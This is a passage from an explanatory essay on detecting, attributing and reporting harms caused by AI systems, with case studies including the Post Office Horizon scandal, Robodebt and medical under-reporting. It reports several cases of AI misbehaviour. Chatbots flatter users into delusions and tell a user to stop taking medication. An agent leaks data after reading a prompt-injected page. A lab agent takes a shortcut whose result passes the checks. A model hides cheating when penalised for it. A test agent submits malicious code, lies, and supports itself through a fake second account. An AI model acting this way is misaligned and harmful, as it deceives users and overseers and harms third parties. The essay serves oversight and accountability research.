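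The researchers also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had come to believe something false and acted on it. Approval was well below average only where users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own.

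The difference may be due to what happened to the users. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, who then blocked or rejected them. Those reactions showed the users their mistake, and they often wrote that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy that Claude had told them was real. Most of these users still believed in it, though some had lost money or become isolated. A believer can easily take such losses as further proof of the conspiracy.

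The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers identified many of the actions against a user's values by the regret in the transcript, so low ratings for those conversations were to be expected. The regret also had to appear in the same conversation. A user who regretted a message a week later and never went back to tell Claude would count as unharmed, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as lower bounds. The high approval for conversations that left people with false beliefs does not depend on regret, and it is more worrying for anyone who relies on ratings to find harm.

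### When the harm impairs the person's judgment

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. According to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the conversation continued until he believed that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption and that ChatGPT was sentient. He had been skeptical at first and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, but the chatbot replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He began warning government authorities in Canada and the United States.

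Nobody responded, and Brooks began to doubt the claims. He stopped believing them when he took them to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him that they were impossible. He later told his story to The New York Times, where a man named James read it. James was then trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI and had spent $900 on a computer to do it. A few paragraphs in, he realized that the same thing had happened to him.

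Both men noticed because of something outside the conversation. Asking the chatbot didn't help Brooks until he could confront it with Gemini's answer. Sharma and colleagues describe users who repeatedly asked Claude whether they were crazy and took each reassurance as proof. In extreme cases, events may test the chatbot's claims, as they did for the woman in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

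Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained 391,562 messages from users, or their families, who said a chatbot had done psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the transcripts came from people who had recognized the harm in themselves or in someone close to them, the study could not include cases that nobody had noticed.

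Friends and relatives are often the ones who notice the harm. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man who offered to look at a friend's code and found that none of it made sense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a psychiatrist learned from some patients' families, rather than from the patients, that AI had played a part before the patients' break with reality. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a support group called the Human Line had around 200 members by early 2026, including friends and family of people who had been through such episodes. One of its founders got involved after a relative, convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, spent three weeks in a hospital against their will.

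But relatives see a person's behavior and seldom see the chats. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. The chatbot can also turn a user against the people most likely to notice the harm. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous.

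Her complaint appears in Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*. Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over about a year and printed eight of the most disturbing. Hers is the only one of the eight made on behalf of a relative. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency about delusions or paranoia, including hers. So although relatives are often the first to notice the harm, users made most of the complaints in this small, unverified set.

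Some complainants had recovered enough to describe what had happened. A user in Florida wrote of eventually realizing that a spiritual and emotional experience had been synthetic. Others seem to have written while they still believed their experiences were real. One in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" to update its model. Another complaint in the FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) alleged that OpenAI had stolen the person's ideas, and cited as evidence that three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed the theft.

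Affected people can be right that something is wrong but mistaken about what it is. For example, a complaint may allege a theft and mention, only as evidence, that three versions of a chatbot told a user the theft was real. An official who looks into the theft will probably find nothing and close the file, though the harm may be what the chatbot told the user.

### People who never hear of the AI, and losses too small to feel

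Users at least know that they have been talking to a machine. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude also judged many people who were not in the conversation. It called users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing one side of the story, and told users to leave them. It wrote breakup messages that users apparently sent word for word. A woman who receives one knows that her relationship is over, but she may never learn that a chatbot recommended ending it, and she can't rate the chatbot's response as the user can.

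Other people notice neither the AI nor the harm. If a landlord's software screens out an application without telling the applicant, the applicant knows only that no one called, which happens to most applicants. Proving what caused a harm is a separate problem that arises only for people who suspect they were harmed.

Some harms are too small for the people affected to notice. Suppose the household agent drifts toward suppliers that cost each customer £6 a year more than they should. Across a million households, the loss is £6 million a year, but no customer could detect their share because bills vary so much with the weather and with who is at home. If annual bills have a standard deviation of £150, each customer's loss is one twenty-fifth of that.

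Combining complaints won't help, because there are none to combine. The company could find the loss by experiment, much as METR did. It could assign 40,000 households at random to the agent and another 40,000 to a simple rule, such as always taking the cheapest published tariff. The difference between the two average bills would then have a standard error of

£150 × √(2 / 40,000) ≈ £1.06,

so a gap of £6 would stand out clearly. Both groups would go through the same winter, which takes care of most of the trouble with correlated cases. The company would need to suspect a problem, though, or to run such experiments as a matter of routine.

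### Failures that anyone can see

Still, people notice a good deal. Users caught the flattery of the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o within days. Most of the complaints to the FTC are about more ordinary problems than delusions. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though FedScoop could not verify any of them. People complained about charges for subscriptions they had canceled, usage limits on plans sold as unlimited, and files that disappeared. One man said he had followed ChatGPT's instructions and wiped his external drives. Gizmodo mentions bad advice on feeding a puppy, which made the dog sick, and on cleaning a washing machine, which burned someone's skin.

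These people could notice the harm without an economist's comparison because they knew what they had paid for, or what their dog had been like the day before. Even a sustained deception can break down when it includes a claim that events will test, such as the promise of a job, which eventually has to start. According to one complaint to the FTC, a man received messages from ChatGPT for three months saying that employers were considering him for jobs, along with two fake offer letters, the second with a salary of $122,000.

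Complaints therefore seem a fairly good way to learn about failures like these, but a poor guide to how common the less visible ones are, since people can't complain about harm they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, feedback about those mistakes may decline and other problems may make up a larger share of what remains. The household agent would then cause fewer wrong charges and dead phone lines, but the £150 loss that no customer notices could stay the same, or grow if training on complaints taught the agent to hide its faults.

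## Tracing a harm back to an AI's action

People who notice a harm still have to connect it to something the AI did. Attributing a harm to an action means claiming that the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the action. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but good records sometimes make it easy to work out.

The household agent's customer with the high January bill can use two bills to prove how much of the increase the agent caused. Last January she used 400 units of electricity at 25p each and paid £100. This January, after the agent switched her tariff, she used 500 units at 28p and paid £140. The same 500 units would have cost £125 on the old tariff, so the switch added £15 and her extra usage added the other £25.

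People can rarely tell from a harm alone what caused it. A dead phone line looks the same to the customer whether the cause was a storm, old wiring or a contract that an AI agent signed.

### How many of the harms an action caused

In a hypothetical case, the agent moves 1,000 households to new broadband contracts, and 60 of them lose their phone line in the following month. Among 1,000 similar households that kept their old contracts, 40 lose theirs. A customer who was moved and lost her line can't tell whether she would have lost it anyway.

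Epidemiologists have the same trouble with a smoker who develops lung cancer, since some people who never smoked develop it too. They can still calculate a share for the whole group. Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk with the action divided by the risk without it. For every RR failures among the switched households, one would have happened anyway, so the share of failures due to the switch is

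(RR − 1) / RR.

Here RR is 60/40 = 1.5, and the share is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the switch caused 20 of the 60 failures. If 120 lines had failed instead of 60, RR would be 3 and the share would be two thirds, or 80 of the 120 failures.

In a civil case, a claimant usually must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The share exceeds one half only when RR is above 2, and some American courts have used a doubled risk as the threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. With an RR of 1.5, each of the 60 households will lose if it sues alone with only these figures, although the company cut off 20 of them. With an RR of 3, all 120 households could win, including the 40 whose lines would have failed anyway.

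A large enough group of households can rule out chance and show that the company caused about 20 failures per thousand switches, even though nobody can say which 20. The company then has to admit this, and it could stop the switches or pay each of the 60 households that had failures a third of its loss.

A company could reasonably dispute the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the switch. If the agent mostly moved people in old houses with bad wiring, part of the difference would come from the houses. The formula also assumes that the switch never prevented a failure. If new contracts rescue some lines that were about to fail, the switch could have caused all 60 failures and prevented the 40 that would otherwise have occurred, and the totals would be the same. One third is therefore a minimum if the groups are comparable. The result also depends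 on the period counted, because a switch that only brings failures forward by a few weeks will raise the count for January but may leave the count for the year unchanged.

The one-third share applies to a household we know nothing more about. If the pendant upstairs stopped working within minutes of the changeover to the new contract, the daughter has a far better case, because a line is unlikely to fail in those particular minutes by chance. But she needs to know the time of the changeover, which is in the supplier's records.

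### What blurs the trail

Delay makes attribution harder because other possible causes accumulate and records disappear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. These limits protect privacy, but records can easily be deleted before anyone discovers a harm, such as an insurance exclusion that a homeowner first reads after a flood.

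A different problem arises when a chain of several AI systems and people leads to a harm. Asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular action can identify everyone as a cause, or no one. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions (prompt injection) and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The leak would not have happened without the malicious page, nor would it have happened if the developer had properly filtered the agent's inputs. The page and the inadequate filtering each fully count as causes, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

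The reverse can happen to the woman with the pendant. If the household agent cancels her phone line on the same day that the supplier's software retires it, either action alone would have cut her off, so each company can truthfully say that its system made no difference. To see that the two actions caused the harm, an investigator has to know about both and ask what would have happened without either. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the company running an agent and the company providing a tool it uses may each hold logs, and that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work.

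Models also change while their names stay the same. A complaint in November may concern a contract that an earlier version of the agent signed in May, and a test of the November version could easily find no fault. Even knowing every change does not always reveal the cause. OpenAI had complete records of its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, but its first explanation of why the model flattered users was still tentative.

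The affected person usually knows the result of an AI's action, but the operator has the records needed to explain it. In the case of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues later tried to explain it from the public advisories, but without the logs they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

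### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office case shows what can happen when the operator both keeps the records and accuses the people affected. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

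Sub-postmasters soon began reporting shortfalls they could not explain. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, found one of about £6,000 in late 2000. He refused to accept liability for losses he had no way to investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls in 2004. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He represented himself, lost, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

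The sub-postmasters noticed the harm almost at once and reported it repeatedly, but they could not prove what had caused it. A sub-postmaster knew she had not taken the money, but to others her denial looked the same as a thief's. To show the software was at fault, she needed detailed transaction data and records of known errors, most of which Fujitsu held.

One fault came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, when the sub-postmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts therefore showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched its records, which no branch could have done, and found traces of the same fault at dozens of other branches over the previous five years.

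Several things made the sub-postmasters hard to believe. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust, and many sub-postmasters recall its staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. It also denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could. Parliament had abolished a rule that made prosecutors show that a computer was working properly, so English courts presumed that it was unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Some sub-postmasters do steal, so each case looked plausible on its own, and every conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon's figures were right.

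In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had asked for data about Horizon's faults, but the Post Office did not disclose everything it should have. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

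Correction took more than two decades. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and Bates and others formed a campaign group that year. In 2013, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported on two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office later ended their work and kept defending Horizon. Bates and 554 others then sued as a group, which gave them the money for a long case and access to Fujitsu's error records. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

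By then Bates had been complaining for over 23 years. The mass exoneration also did not trace each shortfall to a particular fault, which would have been impossible in many cases. Ministers accepted that it would probably clear some people who had stolen. It was a remedy for a group, like paying all 120 households with dead phone lines because the company had cut off 80 of them.

The Post Office could have looked for evidence that Horizon was causing shortfalls without first deciding who was honest. Branches got Horizon at different times, so the Post Office could have compared shortfalls before and after installation, using branches still waiting for the system to check whether something else had changed. A sudden rise after installation would have been hard to explain by theft, because theft would have had to increase in different branches at different times, just as Horizon arrived in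 each.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraud by comparing benefit claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped checking, and record fraud if the person did not answer within ten days. The state demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund.

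The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. Of 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which employees had taken some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have removed some errors, but the two sets of cases may also have differed from the start. Michigan stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

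Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income for the other half, the scheme could average her A$13,000 into A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The government would then ask her to disprove the resulting debt with payslips that might be years old. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million.

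Tracing a harm to its cause is necessary for correcting it but does not guarantee a correction. In this case, anyone who knew the method could see the fault. Critics had publicly explained the averaging error by early 2017, but the government did not concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019.

None of these systems was a modern AI. Horizon kept accounts, MiDAS applied rules, and Robodebt averaged annual income over 26 fortnights. But a person affected by a modern AI's action is in the same position, having to disprove a computer's result with evidence that someone else holds or that no longer exists. The faults in these older systems were easier to find than a language model's would be, because engineers can look for a mistaken rule in ordinary code, but nobody can point to the line that made a chatbot recommend a bad contract. However, a modern agent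 can leave a step-by-step record of what it read, considered and did, which the sub-postmasters would have welcomed.

### Activity logs, preserved models and incident analysis

An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues want it to include the prompts, the material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, its tools' responses, timestamps and identifiers. They also want developers to keep the exact version of the model and a log of changes between versions, because investigators may need to rerun the incident. A rerun may also require the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies.

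Ezell and colleagues' method for using these records comes from aviation and other fields that routinely investigate accidents. Investigators look for three kinds of cause. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term as used here doesn't assume that an AI has a humanlike mind.

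For the dead pendant, the cognitive errors are easy to tell apart in theory. The agent may have overlooked the clause that ended the old phone line. It may have read the clause without realising that medical devices can depend on such a line. It may have realised this and decided that the saving was worth the risk. Or it may have decided to keep the line and sent the supplier the wrong order. The mother suffers the same harm in every case, but the company would need to correct each error differently, and only the third possibility suggests that the agent has the wrong goals.

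The agent's written reasoning is weak evidence for telling them apart. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what led to its answer. They also cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating in its written reasoning could lead it to hide the cheating. An efficient agent that expects an audit would presumably be even better at leaving an innocent-looking record. Logs kept by the phone company or the bank are more reliable evidence of what happened, since the agent did not write them, but they show little about why.

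Logs also have gaps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. But complete logs contain private information that people don't want a company to keep. As a compromise, they propose a default storage period that developers could extend when an investigation requires it, with longer storage for risky work such as financial decisions or purchases. The extension helps only if somebody complains before the logs are deleted. The household agent's logs would need the longer period from the start, since the harm may first appear after the standard period has ended.

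Outsiders usually cannot get access to the records. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, so they can classify harms by type but seldom explain them. Users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the right log. This is useful and easy to provide, but it leaves the company to investigate itself, and Ezell and colleagues think developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. When METR agreed to review a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, the initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides consented. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but people in the sub-postmasters' position would not want to depend on a company's stated intention.

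### Reconstructing an agent's work

Even someone with full access may find an agent's work hard to reconstruct. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent received data on how fruit flies moved while a light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies.

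The agent produced a tidy file, which passed because its numbers fell within the accepted range. The researchers didn't discover that the agent had used one fly instead of the whole group until they went through its steps. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The researchers found the shortcut because they had designed the task, knew the correct method and were looking for failures. Few people affected by an AI have any of these advantages. The case also poses a problem for hindsight auditing in general, because the result was fine and would have given nobody a reason to complain. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong number.

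Records can also be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, had to find the two cities farthest apart from west to east where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. In more complicated work, the evidence may be scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and users often can't tell why an agent dropped a constraint or relied on one source over another.

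Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor substitute for a proper record, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend software that lets a user click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent. This would help a company that buys an agent more than it would help someone with no contract, such as the customer's mother.

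Another AI could read the logs, and a current model can easily read 7,230 words, so length would be much less of a problem. But the log might still be incomplete or misleading, and the affected person would still need someone to run the check for her.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Investigators first need to know which agent to examine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tools for identifying it. Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a person or company, as a licence plate and a registry link a car to its driver. Certification would let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent and carry its certificates.

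Identity binding does not have to make anyone's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. But people can strip identifying metadata from content and may be able to remove watermarks, the hidden marks meant to survive copying. A breakup message that a user copies out of a chatbot and sends from his own phone would probably carry neither. Agent IDs also work only where other people's systems recognise them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) surveys the protocols and products available in late 2026 and concludes that they still leave a gap in legal attribution.

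A case from July 2026 shows how little an affected person may be able to learn alone. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when he noticed that an account called miraholt31 had proposed a malicious change to a network scanning program. He posted a public warning. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which draws on an interview Demir gave to Reuters, the account denied everything. A second account, apparently belonging to a German engineer named Lena Brandt, supported the denial and pressed the program's maintainer to accept the change.

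Demir wondered whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks confirmed that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The two men could establish what the code did and which account had submitted it, but they had no way to know that one AI agent was behind both accounts, or that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running the agent in a cybersecurity test. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, partly because the account was so clearly lying.

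AISI traced the malicious proposal to its own agent. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's activity and found the proposal in one of its runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert readers, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted. The transcripts also revealed the second account. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the supporting comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the comment would seem independent.

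An investigator with only GitHub's records could probably have traced the attack no further than Tor. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in a different run had published its login details for others to use, so even a list of accounts would not have distinguished one agent from another. Demir learned the truth because the operator had kept its transcripts, found the attack and chose to tell him, which a criminal running the same agent would have had every reason not to do.

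The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, had been kept as well as the transcript. Its developer, Anthropic, could therefore test it by restarting the episode from a particular point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Even against the highest of the other rates, RR is 83/13, or about 6.4, and (RR − 1)/RR is about 84%. So at that point in the episode, the choice of model accounted for most of the risk of an attack. The replays do not show how much the test's open internet access contributed, because that would require replays without it. Demir could not have run the replays, because Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of approved organisations.

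## Who reports, and where the reports go

Sinan Can Demir thought he had caught a hacker, and he posted a public warning. Many people who notice a harm and have a good idea of its cause never tell anyone who could act on it.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the path from injury to complaint into naming (recognizing that something has harmed you), blaming (holding someone else responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). These steps roughly match noticing, attribution and report in the audit chain. People drop out at every step, some because they blame themselves. The man who wiped his external drives on ChatGPT's instructions complained to the FTC, but another user might have felt foolish for having no backup and kept quiet.

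In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat measured the later steps with a survey of about 5,000 American households. The survey covered only problems that people had already noticed, and it mostly left out disputes over less than $1,000. For every 1,000 grievances, people made 718 claims and filed 50 court cases. For every 1,000 grievances about discrimination, they made only 294 claims and filed 8 cases. An applicant rejected by an algorithm is probably closer to the people with discrimination grievances, since she may suspect unfair treatment but has little evidence of it.

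A claim offers some hope of a remedy. The household customer whose new tariff added £15 to her January bill might think she has a one in three chance of a refund. Complaining is then worth £5 to her, which may not justify half an hour on the app. A report to a public database would earn her no money because it can only help other people, though she might still write one out of anger or public spirit.

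### How few people report

The best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine, where researchers can search for harms themselves and then check which ones anybody reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects the researchers found had never reached the official reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

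That range makes a count of reports very hard to interpret, because the number of harms is the number of reports divided by the reporting rate. If 18% of harmed people report, 90 reports mean 500 harms, but if 2% do, the same 90 reports mean 4,500.

Most serious side effects also go unreported. In general practice, the median share of unreported side effects was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for both. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring program. The same review describes an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, so very low rates are not inevitable.

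Drug side effect reporting has traditionally depended on doctors and other professionals, who know that the reporting system exists and can describe a reaction in the terms it uses. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that even reactions staff recognize at the bedside may never reach the national system. A person harmed by a chatbot has less training than these professionals but may have a stronger motive to report.

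Patients injured by negligent care have a strong motive to claim compensation, but few file a claim. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio and colleagues, 1991) reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and matched them with malpractice claims. The reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligent care. Eight of them had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after adjusting for sampling. Most of the matched claims came from patients in whose records the reviewers found no negligent injury. A hospital that learned about its mistakes only from claims would have missed nearly all of them and spent much of its time on cases where it had probably done nothing wrong.

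Figures on how often chatbot users leave feedback are hard to find. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that users had rated, but calculating a feedback rate would also require the number of unrated conversations. Complaints to officials are rare. If users act on a false belief in one conversation in 2,000, as they did with Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases a day. Even at a thousandth of that rate, ChatGPT would have about 18,000 cases a year, but the FTC received only 93 complaints of any kind about ChatGPT in about a year. This comparison is rough because it mixes two products, includes users outside the United States and leaves out complaints to OpenAI itself.

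### Who stays silent

A low reporting rate would do less damage if it were the same for everyone. Complaint counts would then be too low, but they would still rank the problems in roughly the right order.

Suppose the household agent wrongly cancels a discount for 100 customers who use the company's app every week and for 400 who get their bills by mail. If 30% of the app users and 5% of the mail customers complain, the company receives 30 complaints from app users and 20 from mail customers. It may conclude that the problem mainly affects app users, although four fifths of the affected customers get their bills by mail. Training the agent on those complaints would teach it the same error.

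Filing a complaint takes time, a command of the language, and some belief that somebody will read it. People lose that belief when earlier complaints have produced no result. Few people would keep calling a helpline as the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton did.

People who depend on the operator have more to lose by reporting. Alan Bates lost his Post Office contract after disputing a shortfall. An employee whose shifts an AI assigns, or a tenant whose landlord uses one to handle repairs, may reasonably put up with a bad decision rather than report it. Dependence can also be emotional. A user attached to a chatbot may worry that the company will change it or take it away if they complain.

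The dead cannot report, so if the mother upstairs dies after a fall because her pendant no longer works, her daughter has to make the complaint. She would be grieving, and she may not know that an AI agent cancelled the phone line. A doctor can report a fatal side effect on a patient's behalf, but nobody has the job of reporting deaths caused by a household agent.

### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

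A neighborhood that sends in few complaints may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell these apart without sending anyone to look. They used residents' reports about street trees to the New York City parks department, which records when several people report the same fallen tree or broken branch.

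Their model describes one incident at a time. A tree falls and stays a problem until the city or somebody else deals with it. Until then, people report it independently of one another at a steady average rate of λ reports a day, so the first report comes an average of 1/λ days after the fall. The city wants to know this delay but can't measure it directly because nobody records when the tree falls.

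The method therefore ignores the time before the first report. The first report shows that the incident exists, and the researchers start their clock at that moment. They count further reports until the city inspects or repairs the tree, or until a fixed limit, which was 100 days in their main analysis. If the rate is steady, people report the tree just as often before the first report as after it, so the later reports reveal the earlier delay. The estimate is

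λ = (further reports on all incidents) / (days of observation for all incidents).

Suppose the researchers follow three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report, and receive two, one and no further reports respectively. The rate is 3 reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the average delay before the first report is 1/0.05 = 20 days.

The researchers have to choose the end of the observation period carefully, because if they stopped just before the second report, they would always count zero duplicates, whatever the true reporting rate was. They prove that the period may depend on the reports already received, as it does when the city hurries to a tree that many people have reported, as long as it does not depend on the reporting rate in any other way. They also prove that without the duplicates, they could not use the reporting data to tell a low rate of incidents from a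 low rate of reporting.

For the real data, Liu and colleagues removed repeated reports by the same caller and let the reporting rate vary with the borough, the type of problem and the inspector's assessment of the tree. They also allowed for incidents that would attract no second report during the observation period, a group that included about two thirds of incidents according to the model. The delays below are based on the rate for the remaining third, so they may be too short for problems that people tend to ignore. They checked their method against storms, for which they knew approximately when the trees had fallen.

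They analyzed requests from mid-2017 to mid-2020. For a typical hazardous tree, the estimated average reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For illegal damage to a tree, it was 15.9 and 30.7 days. For roots damaging a sewer or sidewalk, which residents often can't see, it was 111 and 221 days. People reported dangerous problems faster, but in each case the delay in Queens was about twice as long.

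The reporting rate was higher in neighborhoods with more people per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population. Neighborhoods with higher estimated reporting rates also tended to have higher voter turnout. These are correlations, and the factors overlap too much to tell which of them matter. Some of the links with income and education also differed between New York and Chicago. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalized communities tended to use formal channels while dominant groups relied on informal ones.

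Reporting delay was a large part of the time between an incident and its resolution. For the most dangerous incidents, the median total time was under two days in Manhattan and about two weeks in Queens. In the Bronx, people reported incidents quickly but repairs were slow, so a campaign to encourage reporting would help less there than in Queens. The parks department was considering ranking incidents by when they probably happened rather than when they were first reported, and inspecting more often where people report less.

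The reporting rate in the sense of this audit chain, the share of harms that anyone reports, follows from the same model. If a problem lasts *T* days, the chance of at least one report is

1 − e^(−λ*T*).

A root problem that lasts 100 days would have about a 59% chance of being reported in Manhattan and 36% in Queens. Keeping AI records for only a short time works badly when complaints are slow. By the same formula, if a harm takes 111 days on average to produce a first report, the chance of a report within the 30 days for which Anthropic kept records by default is only about 24%.

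However, many harms from AI do not suit the method, which needs public incidents that several people can come across independently. Liu and colleagues mention bedbugs in an apartment as a case it does not handle easily, and a dead pendant is similar because only one household can report it. Reports about AI also influence one another. When screenshots of GPT‑4o's flattery spread, some users presumably complained because others had. Reports then come faster after the first one, so the method underestimates the original delay.

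The household company could get around the first difficulty by treating a fault, rather than a household, as the incident. Suppose a clause in one supplier's contract cuts off the old phone line in 500 homes. The first complaint shows that the fault exists, and complaints from other homes show how fast customers report it. This works roughly as long as the cutoffs are spread out over time and only a small share of the 500 have complained. Staff would also need to recognize that a complaint about a pendant and one about a burglar alarm concern the same clause.

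### Where a complaint about AI goes

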